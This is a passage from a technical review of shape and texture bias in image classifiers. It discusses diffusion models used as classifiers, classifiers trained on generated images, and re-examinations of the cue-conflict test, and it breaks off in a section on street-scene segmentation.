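If classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images lean towards shape because the images have poor textures, the cause should show up in the generators. Two lines of work are relevant. In one, researchers used text-to-image models as classifiers and ran the cue-conflict test on them directly, finding shape biases above 90%. In the other, researchers trained classifiers on only the structure or only the texture of generated images to see which makes better training data.

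### Using a generator as a classifier

A text-to-image model goes from a class name to a picture, and a classifier has to go the other way. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, reversed the direction without any further training by using the size of the model's denoising errors. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Add a random amount of noise to the picture.
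2. Have the model remove the noise under the prompt "A bad photo of a cat", then remove the same noise under "A bad photo of an elephant", and so on for every class.
3. For each prompt, measure the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original picture.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, average the errors for each class, and predict the class with the lowest average.

The justification is Bayes' rule:

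p(class | image) ∝ p(image | class) × p(class)

If all classes are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is the class under which the image is most probable. A diffusion model can't compute that probability exactly, but its denoising error gives an approximate bound on it, and a lower error means a higher bound. The prediction is therefore the class that minimizes

average of w(t) × ‖image − reconstruction‖²

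where t is the noise level, from 0 to 1, and w(t) = e^(−7t) gives most of the weight to low noise levels. For Imagen, Google's diffusion model, the error is a difference between pixels. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, so there the error is a difference between compressed versions.

This is far too slow for everyday use. Clark and Jaini cut the computation by a factor of up to a thousand by using the same noise for all classes and dropping unlikely classes early, but the model still has to make tens of reconstructions per class. The method is reasonably accurate, with Imagen classifying 62.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly and Stable Diffusion 61.9%. CLIP scored 75.1%, or 63.4% on photographs shrunk to Imagen's input size of 64 by 64 pixels.

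*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) measured the shape bias of these classifiers and of Parti, which isn't a diffusion model. Parti turns an image into a sequence of coded pieces and predicts each piece from the earlier ones, so it can compute an image's probability under a prompt without adding or removing noise. The shape accuracies in the table come from Clark and Jaini's study.

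| Classifier | Shape bias | Shape accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 84.4% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 72.5% |
| Parti | 92% | not reported |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | not reported |
| People (average) | 96% | not reported |

The previous record among models was 87%, held by ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters that Google trained on four billion images.

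Imagen and Stable Diffusion have both high shape bias and high shape accuracy, so they do recognize the shapes. High shape bias alone would not show this, because a model can have it even when its shape accuracy is low. If the two studies used matching set-ups, Imagen assigned only about 1% of the images to their texture class, and Stable Diffusion about 5%.

The lead over CLIP depends on the prompts. Each generator received a single prompt per class, "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name. With that same prompt CLIP has a shape bias of 80%, and the usual practice of averaging over 80 prompts lowers it to 57%. The like-for-like lead of the generators is therefore 12 to 19 points, not 35 to 42. (The single prompt isn't better for CLIP overall, since it cuts its average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images from 0.71 to 0.55.)

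### Is denoising the cause?

Jaini and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions usually had little texture. They proposed that denoising makes a model rely on low frequencies, the broad variations in an image that carry its layout, because noise hides fine detail first. Consistent with this, Imagen recognized blurred images as well as people did. Across about 60 models, accuracy on blurred images correlated with shape bias (r = 0.59).

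To test the idea more directly, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with diffusion-style noise:

noisy image = a × image + √(1 − a²) × noise

with a new random value of a between 0 and 1 for each image. The network only had to classify the noisy images, not clean them up.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21% | 0.56 |
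| Noise in training only | 57% | 0.57 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 |

The 57% is better evidence of what the network learned than the 78% that Jaini and colleagues emphasize, because noise in the test images hides part of their texture, much as blur does, and also makes the network less accurate. Part of the rise to 57% may come from longer training, since the noise-trained network went through the photographs 300 times and the ordinary one 90 times. But when Hermann and colleagues tripled the length of training, shape bias rose by only seven points, so most of the 36-point rise is probably due to the noise used in training.

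Noise can thus make a network more shape-biased without any generated images. But noise isn't necessary for a high shape-bias score, since Parti reached 92% without denoising.

Wolff and colleagues have a simpler explanation for Imagen. The full Imagen system has three stages, which produce larger and larger images, but only the first can serve as a classifier, because the later stages follow the small image they receive so closely that the prompt hardly affects their output. The Imagen classifier therefore receives every test image at 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking an image removes fine detail, as blur does. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the test images in the same way and enlarged them again, the shape bias of their OpenCLIP model rose just as it had with blur. They conclude that the loss of detail alone can account for Imagen's score. Shrinking the images also made OpenCLIP's mistakes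 more like people's, raising kappa from 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.31 for Imagen.

This is a strong objection to attributing the 99% to learning to generate images, but it applies less well to the other two generators. Stable Diffusion received the images at 512 by 512 pixels and Parti at 256 by 256, both larger than the original 224 by 224, so shrinking can't explain their scores. Stable Diffusion might lose detail when it compresses the image. But Jaini and colleagues found that it was much more accurate than Imagen on images that contained only high-frequency detail, and it still followed shape in 93% of its decisions. It can evidently use fine detail to some extent and still classify mostly by shape.

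### Changing only the training objective

Imagen, Parti and CLIP differ in size, training data and the way they process text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of learning to generate. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept all of this fixed and varied only the training objective. They used joint energy-based models. Such a model is an ordinary classifier network with one score per class, but the scores have two uses:

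p(class | image) = exp(score of the class) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

p(image) ∝ sum of exp(score) over all classes

Relative to one another, the scores give the probability of each class. Together, they indicate how probable the image itself is. Training maximizes a mixture of both:

α × log p(image) + (1 − α) × log p(class | image)

Rescaling keeps either term from dominating the other. With α = 0 the network is a plain classifier, and with α = 1 it learns only what images look like.

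To learn p(image), the network needs improbable images as well as photographs, and it generates the improbable ones itself. It takes one of its stored earlier attempts and changes it in 20 small steps, each making the image more probable according to the network's current scores. Training then raises the probability of the photographs and lowers that of the network's own images. These networks therefore learn partly from generated images, but all their labelled examples are ImageNet photographs, which Chang Ortega and colleagues compressed with Stable Diffusion's encoder to save computation.

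They trained eleven versions, with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached about 0.7 in the best mixed models, well above that of an ordinary ResNet-50. The score at α = 1 isn't meaningful because that network never learned to tell classes apart.

Chang Ortega and colleagues tested the networks on six kinds of human-like behaviour and concluded that a mixture of the two objectives always does best. That conclusion is too strong for shape bias, because the score keeps rising toward the purely generative end of the range as far as it can be measured, and there is no valid score at that end.

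They argue that a classifier can do well by spotting a patch of fur, whereas a model of whole images has to give high probability to coherent pictures, and shape contributes a lot to coherence. In a further experiment that supports this, they changed cue-conflict images in small steps to make them more probable according to each network, using the same procedure as in training. For networks with α of 0.3 or more, this weakened the borrowed texture, kept the outline, and raised shape bias further. It made almost no difference for the plain classifier.

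All eleven networks received images of the same size, so shrinking can't explain why some have a stronger shape bias than others. The generative objective might still work by teaching a network to discount fine detail. If so, Wolff and colleagues would be right about the mechanism, even though they used a filter to create the blur. Each score comes from only two training runs, but a steady rise across ten values of α is unlikely to be chance.

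### Why the preference stays behind in the generator

Stable Diffusion follows shape in 93% of its decisions. Singh and colleagues tested classifiers trained on its images and found shape biases between 0.33 and 0.71, depending mostly on the prompts. The classifiers therefore do not pick up most of the generator's shape bias from its images.

At first this looks odd. A classifier that learned perfectly from an endless supply of images from a generator G would end up with

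p(class | image) ∝ p_G(image | class)

If classes are equally common, a network trained on a generator's images should agree with Clark and Jaini's procedure, which uses the generator itself as the classifier, but only on the kind of image that the generator produces. When prompted for a cat, Stable Diffusion draws fur and hardly ever elephant skin. The training images therefore don't determine how to classify a cat with elephant skin, and the network's answer depends on whether shape or texture was easier to learn. Clark and Jaini's procedure instead compares how well the image fits what the generator has learned about cats and about elephants, and the cat is a better fit.

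A classifier trained on generated images therefore depends on the quality of the shapes and textures in those images, not on the generator's own bias toward shape or texture.

### Classifiers that see only structure or only texture

Adamkiewicz and colleagues examined this quality in their comparison of thirteen generators. They took 100,000 images from each generator, 500 for each of the 200 classes, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set. They tested each network on real photographs and compared its accuracy with that of a ResNet-50 trained on 100,000 real photographs. The difference is the gap to real data.

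To find the source of the gap, they repeated the comparison with parts of the image removed:

- **Structure only.** A pretrained network, Depth Anything V2, turns the image into a depth map, which keeps the form of the object and the layout of the scene but no colour or surface pattern. A ResNet-50 trains and is tested on these maps.
- **Texture only.** BagNet is Brendel and Bethge's network, which sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels.
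- **Low frequencies only.** A low-pass filter keeps the broad variations and blurs the rest.
- **High frequencies only.** A high-pass filter keeps the fine detail and removes the broad variations.

If bad textures cause the gap, it should shrink when the classifier sees only depth maps and grow when it sees only small patches.

This happened for every generator Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested. The filters gave a similar result, with a larger gap for high frequencies than for low ones. The paper shows these gaps only in graphs, so it is hard to say exactly how much larger the high-frequency gaps are.

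Their description of the filters also seems to contain a mistake. As described, the high-pass filter keeps frequencies up to 0.2 times the Nyquist frequency (the highest frequency that a grid of pixels can represent), and the low-pass filter keeps those above 0.8 times that limit. This is the wrong way round, and it is unclear from the text whether the names or the inequality signs are wrong. If the names are swapped, the filters keep only the lowest and the highest fifth of the range. If the signs are swapped, each filter keeps four fifths, and the two overlap between 0.2 and 0.8 times the limit. The results make sense only if "low-pass" has its usual meaning, but the cut-offs remain uncertain.

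Depth maps remove colour and lighting along with texture, so unrealistic colours could account for part of the improvement. The network that estimates depth may also smooth out small errors in shape, such as a badly drawn paw, and make the structure of generated images look better than it is.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote their detailed prompts by having a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then adding the description after the class name. With these prompts, accuracy rose for whole images, depth maps and images filtered to low frequencies, but barely for small patches and images filtered to high frequencies. A caption can specify a dog in the snow with its mouth open, but it has little effect on how the generator renders the fur.

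### Newer generators

With only the class name as a prompt, the decline from older to newer generators runs through most of the list:

| Generator | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
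| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| FLUX-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline isn't steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than two older models. The remaining three generators, fast versions that need only four denoising steps instead of 50, scored between 10.3% and 16.1%. For Stable Diffusion XL, accuracy fell from 30.5% to 10.3% with the fast version.

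Much of the decline has to do with the variety of the images rather than how each one looks. Networks trained on photographs classified the generated images fairly well, so the images show what the prompts asked for. Adamkiewicz and colleagues then computed two measures from the CLIP features of real and generated images. Density is high when many generated images lie close to real ones. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby. Many of the generators that gave poor training data had high density and low coverage, which means they kept producing the same few kinds of picture. Detailed captions increased coverage and helped the newer generators most.

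The newer images also tend to show one object in the centre against a plain or blurred background, which could affect shape bias even if their textures were accurate. Hermann and colleagues found that training on the centres of photographs raised shape bias. A generator that always puts the object in the middle may have a similar effect, although random cropping during training would undo some of it.

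Lack of variety also complicates the texture result. A patch classifier does badly on real photographs whether the generator draws unrealistic fur or realistic fur of only one kind. The comparison between depth maps and patches can't distinguish these two causes. Singh and colleagues had suggested lack of variety as a possible reason for their classifiers' shape bias.

### Fine detail lost in the autoencoder

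One experiment does isolate rendering. In Stable Diffusion and most later generators, an encoder compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion process works on this grid instead of on pixels, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. Every image that such a generator produces comes out of the decoder, however good the diffusion model is.

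Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed their real training photographs through the autoencoders of three generators, without running diffusion. The photographs kept their subjects, poses and variety, and changed only in what the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The researchers then trained classifiers on these reconstructions and tested them on unaltered photographs.

| Autoencoder | Whole image | High-pass only | Low-pass only |
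|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| FLUX | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Passing photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder lowers a classifier's accuracy by 14 points when the classifier can use only fine detail, and by 1.4 points when it can use only broad variations. This is the clearest evidence that a generator damages texture more than shape, because the photographs are otherwise the same.

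The autoencoder explains little of the total gap, however. With whole images, it lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, while the full gap between photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.5 images is 27.5 points. It also does not explain why newer generators do worse. FLUX's autoencoder does no more harm than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, yet accuracy with FLUX images is less than half that with Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

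According to Adamkiewicz and colleagues, Riccardo Corvi and colleagues observed in 2023 that images from diffusion models depart from the regular frequency pattern of photographs, often with a shift towards high frequencies. Unlike the smooth abstract images that gave Benarous and colleagues their highest shape bias, Stable Diffusion images have plenty of fine detail, but some of it differs from the detail in photographs. Blurring photographs would therefore poorly imitate what a classifier gets from a diffusion model.

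### From useful textures to preferred textures

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured how much a classifier can learn from shape alone or texture alone in generated images and still apply to real photographs. They trained each structure or texture classifier on only one cue, so these classifiers can't show which cue a network favours when both are present. They did not run the cue-conflict test on the networks trained on whole images. They therefore did not test whether classifiers trained on generated images favour shape because the shapes in those images are better.

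Learning useful textures from generated images may or may not make a network prefer texture. Suppose a network learns what elephant skin looks like from Stable Diffusion images. The skin in a cue-conflict image is transferred from a real photograph and may not match what the network has learned. If it doesn't, the network would give fewer texture answers, which alone would raise its shape bias. This fits the scores of most of Singh and colleagues' classifiers.

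But training on generated images doesn't penalize cues that fail on photographs. If a generator always draws the same fur on its cats, that fur identifies a cat almost perfectly within the training set. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image recognized nearly all new images from that generator, so some cue in them was very reliable, and it may well have been texture. Such a network could rely heavily on texture and still do badly on real surfaces.

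An easy way to test part of this is to pass photographs through an autoencoder, train a ResNet-50 on the altered photographs, run the cue-conflict test, and count shape and texture decisions separately. If damage to fine detail is enough to cause a preference for shape, texture accuracy should fall and shape accuracy should hold steady or rise.

The closest existing result comes from the energy-based models, all trained on photographs compressed by a Stable Diffusion encoder. The plain classifier among them had the lowest shape bias of the valid scores, so compression alone did not produce the shape bias of 0.7 seen in the best mixed models. However, its test images were also compressed, so their textures had been through the same process as those in its training images. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion images lacks this advantage when tested on uncompressed cue-conflict images.

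## Three re-examinations of the cue-conflict test

The shape-bias scores of synthetic clones all come from the cue-conflict test, and three groups have recently disputed what that test measures. Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. Doshi and colleagues made pictures whose pieces can be rearranged to show a different animal.

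The three groups partly talk past one another, because "texture bias" can refer to three different properties of a model:

- Preference is which cue decides the answer when shape and texture disagree.
- Reliance is how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary images when one cue is missing.
- Sensitivity is how well the model recognizes a class from one cue alone.

Suppose a network recognizes elephants equally well by their outline and by their skin. Blurring the skin doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the outline is enough, so its reliance on texture is low. But it may still classify every cat with elephant skin as an elephant, which is a complete preference for texture. The cue-conflict test measures only this preference, not how much the network relies on texture.

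### Problems with the images

The test assumes that style transfer combines the shape of one class with the texture of another and adds nothing else. To check this, Kim and colleagues ranked the 16 classes by how accurately ImageNet networks recognize their shapes in conflict images. They compared this ranking with the rankings for edge drawings and silhouettes. The conflict-image ranking agreed mainly with the one for edge drawings, so style transfer seems to preserve local lines better than the overall outline.

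Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contain some shape. This is easy to see for manufactured objects, since a "bottle texture" is an image of many bottles, each with its own outline. Burgert and colleagues raise the same objection and add that the textures carry colour too. Some answers counted as texture decisions may therefore be responses to small shapes or to colour. Correlations over 16 classes are rough evidence, but the example images support the same conclusion.

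The two cues also differ in strength, because style transfer has no setting that guarantees equal amounts of each. A keyboard redrawn with elephant skin is hardly recognizable as a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both classes in the conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two observers), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

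If people often can't tell what a texture is, their 96% shape bias partly reflects textures they failed to recognize, which complicates the comparison with networks. Geirhos and colleagues made sure that their networks could classify every source image, but did not screen the textures with people in the same way.

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours the texture class, since CNNs add up local evidence from the whole image. Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of the background with a version of the conflict images, developed by Tartaglini and colleagues, in which the texture fills only the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, masking the background raised the score about as much as training on stylized images raises it on the unmasked test. (Doshi and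 colleagues adjusted their scores for shape accuracy, so they aren't on the usual scale.)

Doshi and colleagues conclude that suppressing texture alone can raise the score. Masking may also make the shape easier to see by giving the object a clean outline. Either way, the score rises as much as it does after the best-known method for reducing texture bias, even though the network hasn't changed. A shape bias of 22% therefore describes a network's behaviour on one set of images, and it is safer to compare networks on the same images.

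### Problems with the score

Kim and colleagues argue that the shape-bias ratio is informative only alongside the shape and texture accuracies. In their example, a model that names the shape class on 8% of the images and the texture class on 2% has a shape bias of 0.8. A model that names the shape class on 80% and the texture class on 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognizes ten times as many shapes and textures.

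They also object to limiting the answers to 16 classes. Suppose a network's top three predictions for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. Rabbit isn't one of the 16 classes, so the usual protocol records "cat". If the image has the shape of a cat, this counts as a shape decision, even though the network ranked "rabbit" first.

When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 labels, ImageNet-trained CNNs had an average shape accuracy of only 4% and a texture accuracy of 21%, so about three quarters of the answers matched neither cue. When they restricted answers to 16 classes, the reported averages were 20% and 30%. These averages are puzzling because they give a shape bias of 0.40, about twice the average of the 16-class scores listed for the individual CNNs. ResNet-50's shape bias is similar in both settings, at just under 0.2 with all labels and 0.22 with 16 classes.

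### REFINED-BIAS

In REFINED-BIAS, each image contains only one cue. Kim and colleagues chose ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as clock, hourglass and iPod, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs per class, mostly from the web, and processed them in three steps:

1. A segmentation network separates the object from its background.
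2. For a shape class, the procedure blurs the inside of the object and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. For a texture class, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them, which removes the outline.
3. People discard images that failed. Repeating the main analyses without this step gave the same conclusions.

People recognized 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. The comparison with the conflict images favours the new images somewhat, because a single cue is easier to name than one of two competing cues. CNNs also did much better on the new images than on the conflict images, averaging 46% accuracy for shape and 63% for texture when all 1,000 labels were allowed.

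The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all labels:

sensitivity = average over images of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

The correct class scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. Kim and colleagues compute this separately for shape images and texture images to get a shape sensitivity and a texture sensitivity. They then divide shape sensitivity by the sum of the two to get a preference score. This score is also a ratio, but they report it alongside both sensitivities.

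The table shows some of the 32 versions of ResNet-50 they tested. Blended photographs are mixtures of two training images. Adversarial training uses photographs altered by adversarial attacks.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias (cue-conflict test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Photographs and stylized images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
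| The same, then photographs only | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Blended and partly erased photographs | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The last row shows most clearly how the cue-conflict ratio can mislead. Strong adversarial training more than triples shape bias, but the network recognizes shapes less well than an ordinary one. Blended photographs improve the recognition of both cues but slightly lower shape bias. After the Stylized-ImageNet network is fine-tuned on photographs (third row), its shape bias is almost back to the ordinary level, but it still recognizes shapes considerably better than an ordinary network.

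Kim and colleagues also compressed trained networks by storing their numbers with fewer bits, from 32 down to 2. Accuracy on photographs and both sensitivities fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose, so damaging a network can make it look more shape-biased.

A test on Brendel and Bethge's patch network supports the new measure. The network uses only small image patches, so it should rely far more on texture than on shape. Its shape sensitivity was 0.05 and its texture sensitivity was 0.72.

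The new benchmark also has problems. The ordinary ResNet-50 is nearly equally sensitive to shape and texture, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't rely strongly on texture. But the shapes and textures come from different classes, so this balance depends on which classes they chose. When they used classes without a distinctive cue, the expected effects of shape-focused training disappeared. Equal sensitivities also can't show which cue the model would follow when the two conflict.

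The shape images are line drawings, and Kalischek and colleagues found that stylized training helps with edge drawings but not with silhouettes. Part of the stylized networks' rise in shape sensitivity may therefore come from a better ability to recognize line drawings.

Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that its results matched the effects they expected from each kind of training. They criticize the cue-conflict test because the rise in shape bias it measured after shape-focused training wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). But that group contained only three networks, and all three had a higher shape bias than the ordinary network.

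### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much models rely on shape, texture and colour by altering 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 classes, in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts the overall shape. Using a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape, such as the outline of a paw. A bilateral filter smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, which weakens texture. Converting the image to grayscale removes colour.

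Twenty people saw each of the same images for a fifth of a second and chose its class from a list of names. The 2018 experiment had used icons instead, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that these silhouettes made people more likely to choose by shape. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
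|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was weakened. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs, however, were much more sensitive to the loss of texture.

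The 28% is good evidence against the idea that small patches of texture are enough for this network. Each square in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its fur or metal texture intact, yet most of the accuracy is gone. However, shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying only them onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's score to 54%, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the edges explain only part of the loss.

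A more serious problem is that the two treatments aren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling with a 6 by 6 grid leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy under shuffling simply because more of the cue is missing.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the treatments comparable. They described every image by simple measurements of its patterns at several scales, then calculated how clearly the 16 classes separate:

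separability = spread between classes / spread within classes

damage = 1 − separability of altered images / separability of original images

A damage of 0 means that the classes are as distinct as before. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and bent them smoothly along a grid to disrupt shape. Bending avoids the artificial edges that shuffling creates. They then compared how much accuracy networks kept under blur and under bending at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

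This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but it isn't final either. The damage measure depends on the hand-designed measurements, which may miss information that a network uses. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the measure to the same 800 original images that serve as its baseline, so it may exaggerate how distinct the classes originally were. Blur and bending are only two of many ways to weaken texture and shape. It is therefore still unclear whether ImageNet CNNs rely more on shape or on texture, although their preference for texture on conflict images is well established.

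### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues wanted a test that a model can't pass by ignoring texture. Each of their pictures consists of 16 squares in a 4 by 4 grid. In one arrangement the squares show a wolf, for example, and in another they show an elephant. The diffusion model DeepFloyd-IF draws both at once:

1. The procedure fixes a random rearrangement of the squares and starts from noise.
2. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture under a prompt for the first animal, and the noise in the rearranged picture under a prompt for the second.
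3. The procedure puts the second prediction back into the original order, combines it with the first, and removes the combined noise.

There are 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model classifies both pictures correctly, so random guessing would score 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. Because both pictures contain the same squares, a model that doesn't use their arrangement can't get both right.

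An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Networks limited to small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that the seams between the squares don't reveal the answer. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned from images and text, scored 77.8%, although the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet.

Stylized and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the configural score. Doshi and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced a style-trained ResNet-50 and found that its decisions often depended on small fragments rather than the whole object. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a style-trained network did poorly on hidden shapes.

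Across the 86 networks, the configural score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64. The configural score predicted robustness to noise better than shape bias did, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.62. Small differences between models mean little, however, since ResNet-50's score amounts to 12 pairs out of 72. The pictures are all generated paintings of animals, so results might be different for photographs of chairs or trucks.

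### What the original test is still good for

A model's preference between shape and texture matters when the two cues disagree in real life, as in a sculpture with the outline of a cat and the surface of stone. We can't predict the model's answer here from its reliance on texture in ordinary photographs or its ability to recognize shapes in line drawings. The cue-conflict test is a better guide because the model has to choose between the cues. Since preference differs from reliance, an ordinary ResNet-50 can strongly prefer texture on conflict images and still lose most of its accuracy when the squares of a photograph are shuffled.

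Kim and colleagues' criticisms apply mainly when the score is used as a general measure of how well a model uses shape. *The Shape of Events* uses the score more carefully. Its networks learned partly from a model trained on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness, and they had a higher shape bias than ordinary networks. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki treat the higher score by itself only as a shift in preference towards shape. They also claim that the networks depend less on fine texture, but they base this on other evidence, such as how well the networks handle JPEG compression, which removes some of that texture. When they cut test images into squares and shuffled them, their networks lost accuracy faster than an ordinary one as the squares became smaller. This result and the cue-conflict score together are stronger evidence that the networks use shape than either is alone.

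### Classifiers trained on generated images

The ratio's ambiguity is an especially serious problem for classifiers trained only on generated images, because many of them recognize real objects poorly. SynViT-B classifies about half of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the worst classifier that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained gets one in ten right. In their experiments, generators whose images led to low overall accuracy also led to low accuracy in classifiers that saw only structure and in those that saw only texture, though the harm was greater for texture.

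Shape bias can rise even when a network recognizes fewer shapes than before. Hermann and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape accuracy of 11.7% and a texture accuracy of 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. If training on generated images lowered shape accuracy to 10% and texture accuracy to 12%, shape bias would rise to about 45%. Kim and colleagues' study found this kind of rise in compressed networks.

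Weaker texture recognition may not explain every case of higher shape bias. When Yuan and colleagues added generated images to a set of photographs, shape accuracy nearly doubled. Fan and colleagues' CLIP model trained on a mixture of real and generated images matched the ImageNet accuracy of the one trained on real images but had a higher shape bias. It could still be worse at recognizing textures.

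None of the three re-examinations included a model trained only on GAN or diffusion images. Kim and colleagues and Doshi and colleagues came closest, each testing networks trained on stylized photographs.

REFINED-BIAS would be the easiest of the three to apply, since Kim and colleagues have released their images and the clones already exist. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet photographs had a shape sensitivity of 0.72 and a texture sensitivity of 0.64 on this test. If poor texture recognition explains SynViT-B's high shape bias, its texture sensitivity should be well below 0.64 and its shape sensitivity no higher than 0.72. The version trained with CLIP templates would have an advantage on the shape images, because its training set includes sketches.

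The other two tests would need more adjustment. Clones cope badly with blur, apparently because their training images are so clean. A loss of accuracy after smoothing therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that they rely on texture. The visual anagrams come from a diffusion model, which might make them more familiar to a network trained on diffusion images than to one trained on photographs. A fair comparison would need some anagrams made without a diffusion model, or at least a check that the clones have no general advantage on generated paintings.

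## Street-scene segmentation trained on restyled images

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel in an image, for example as road, person or traffic light, so that a self-driving car can locate each thing. A classifier gives only one label for the whole image. Training on restyled photographs, as with Stylized-ImageNet, makes segmentation networks rely less on texture, as it does with classifiers, though researchers needed a new test to show this for segmentation.

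The cue-conflict test doesn't carry over to street scenes because each of its images has only one shape class and one texture class, while a street scene contains dozens of objects. Redrawing the whole scene with one texture would give every region the same texture class, but the shape class would still vary by region. Giving each object its own wrong texture would require collecting textures and assigning them to objects. Roads and sky are also difficult because they have no outline of their own. The edge of a road, for example, depends on the kerb and whatever is parked there. Shuffling squares of the image, as Burgert and colleagues did with ordinary photographs, moves the pixels away from their labels.

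### Smoothed and shuffled scenes

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) make two altered copies of each image, one with little texture and one with little shape, and compare how well a network does on each. This avoids using images in which shape and texture conflict.

The copy with little texture comes from edge-enhancing diffusion, which is unrelated to diffusion models. It lets colour spread through the image in thousands of small steps, much as heat spreads through metal. Colour moves at full speed along an edge but more slowly across it:

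speed across an edge = 1 / √(1 + (gradient / κ)²)

The gradient measures how sharply the image changes at that point, and κ is a constant that sets how strong an edge must be to slow the spread of colour. Where the gradient is three times κ, the speed is 0.32. After 5,792 steps, asphalt and leaves become smooth patches of colour, while a car keeps its outline.

To make the copy with little shape, the procedure scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point. This divides the image into irregular pieces called Voronoi cells. The procedure then fills each cell with a piece of the same image taken from a random position. It changes the label map in the same way, so a piece of road keeps the label "road" wherever it lands.

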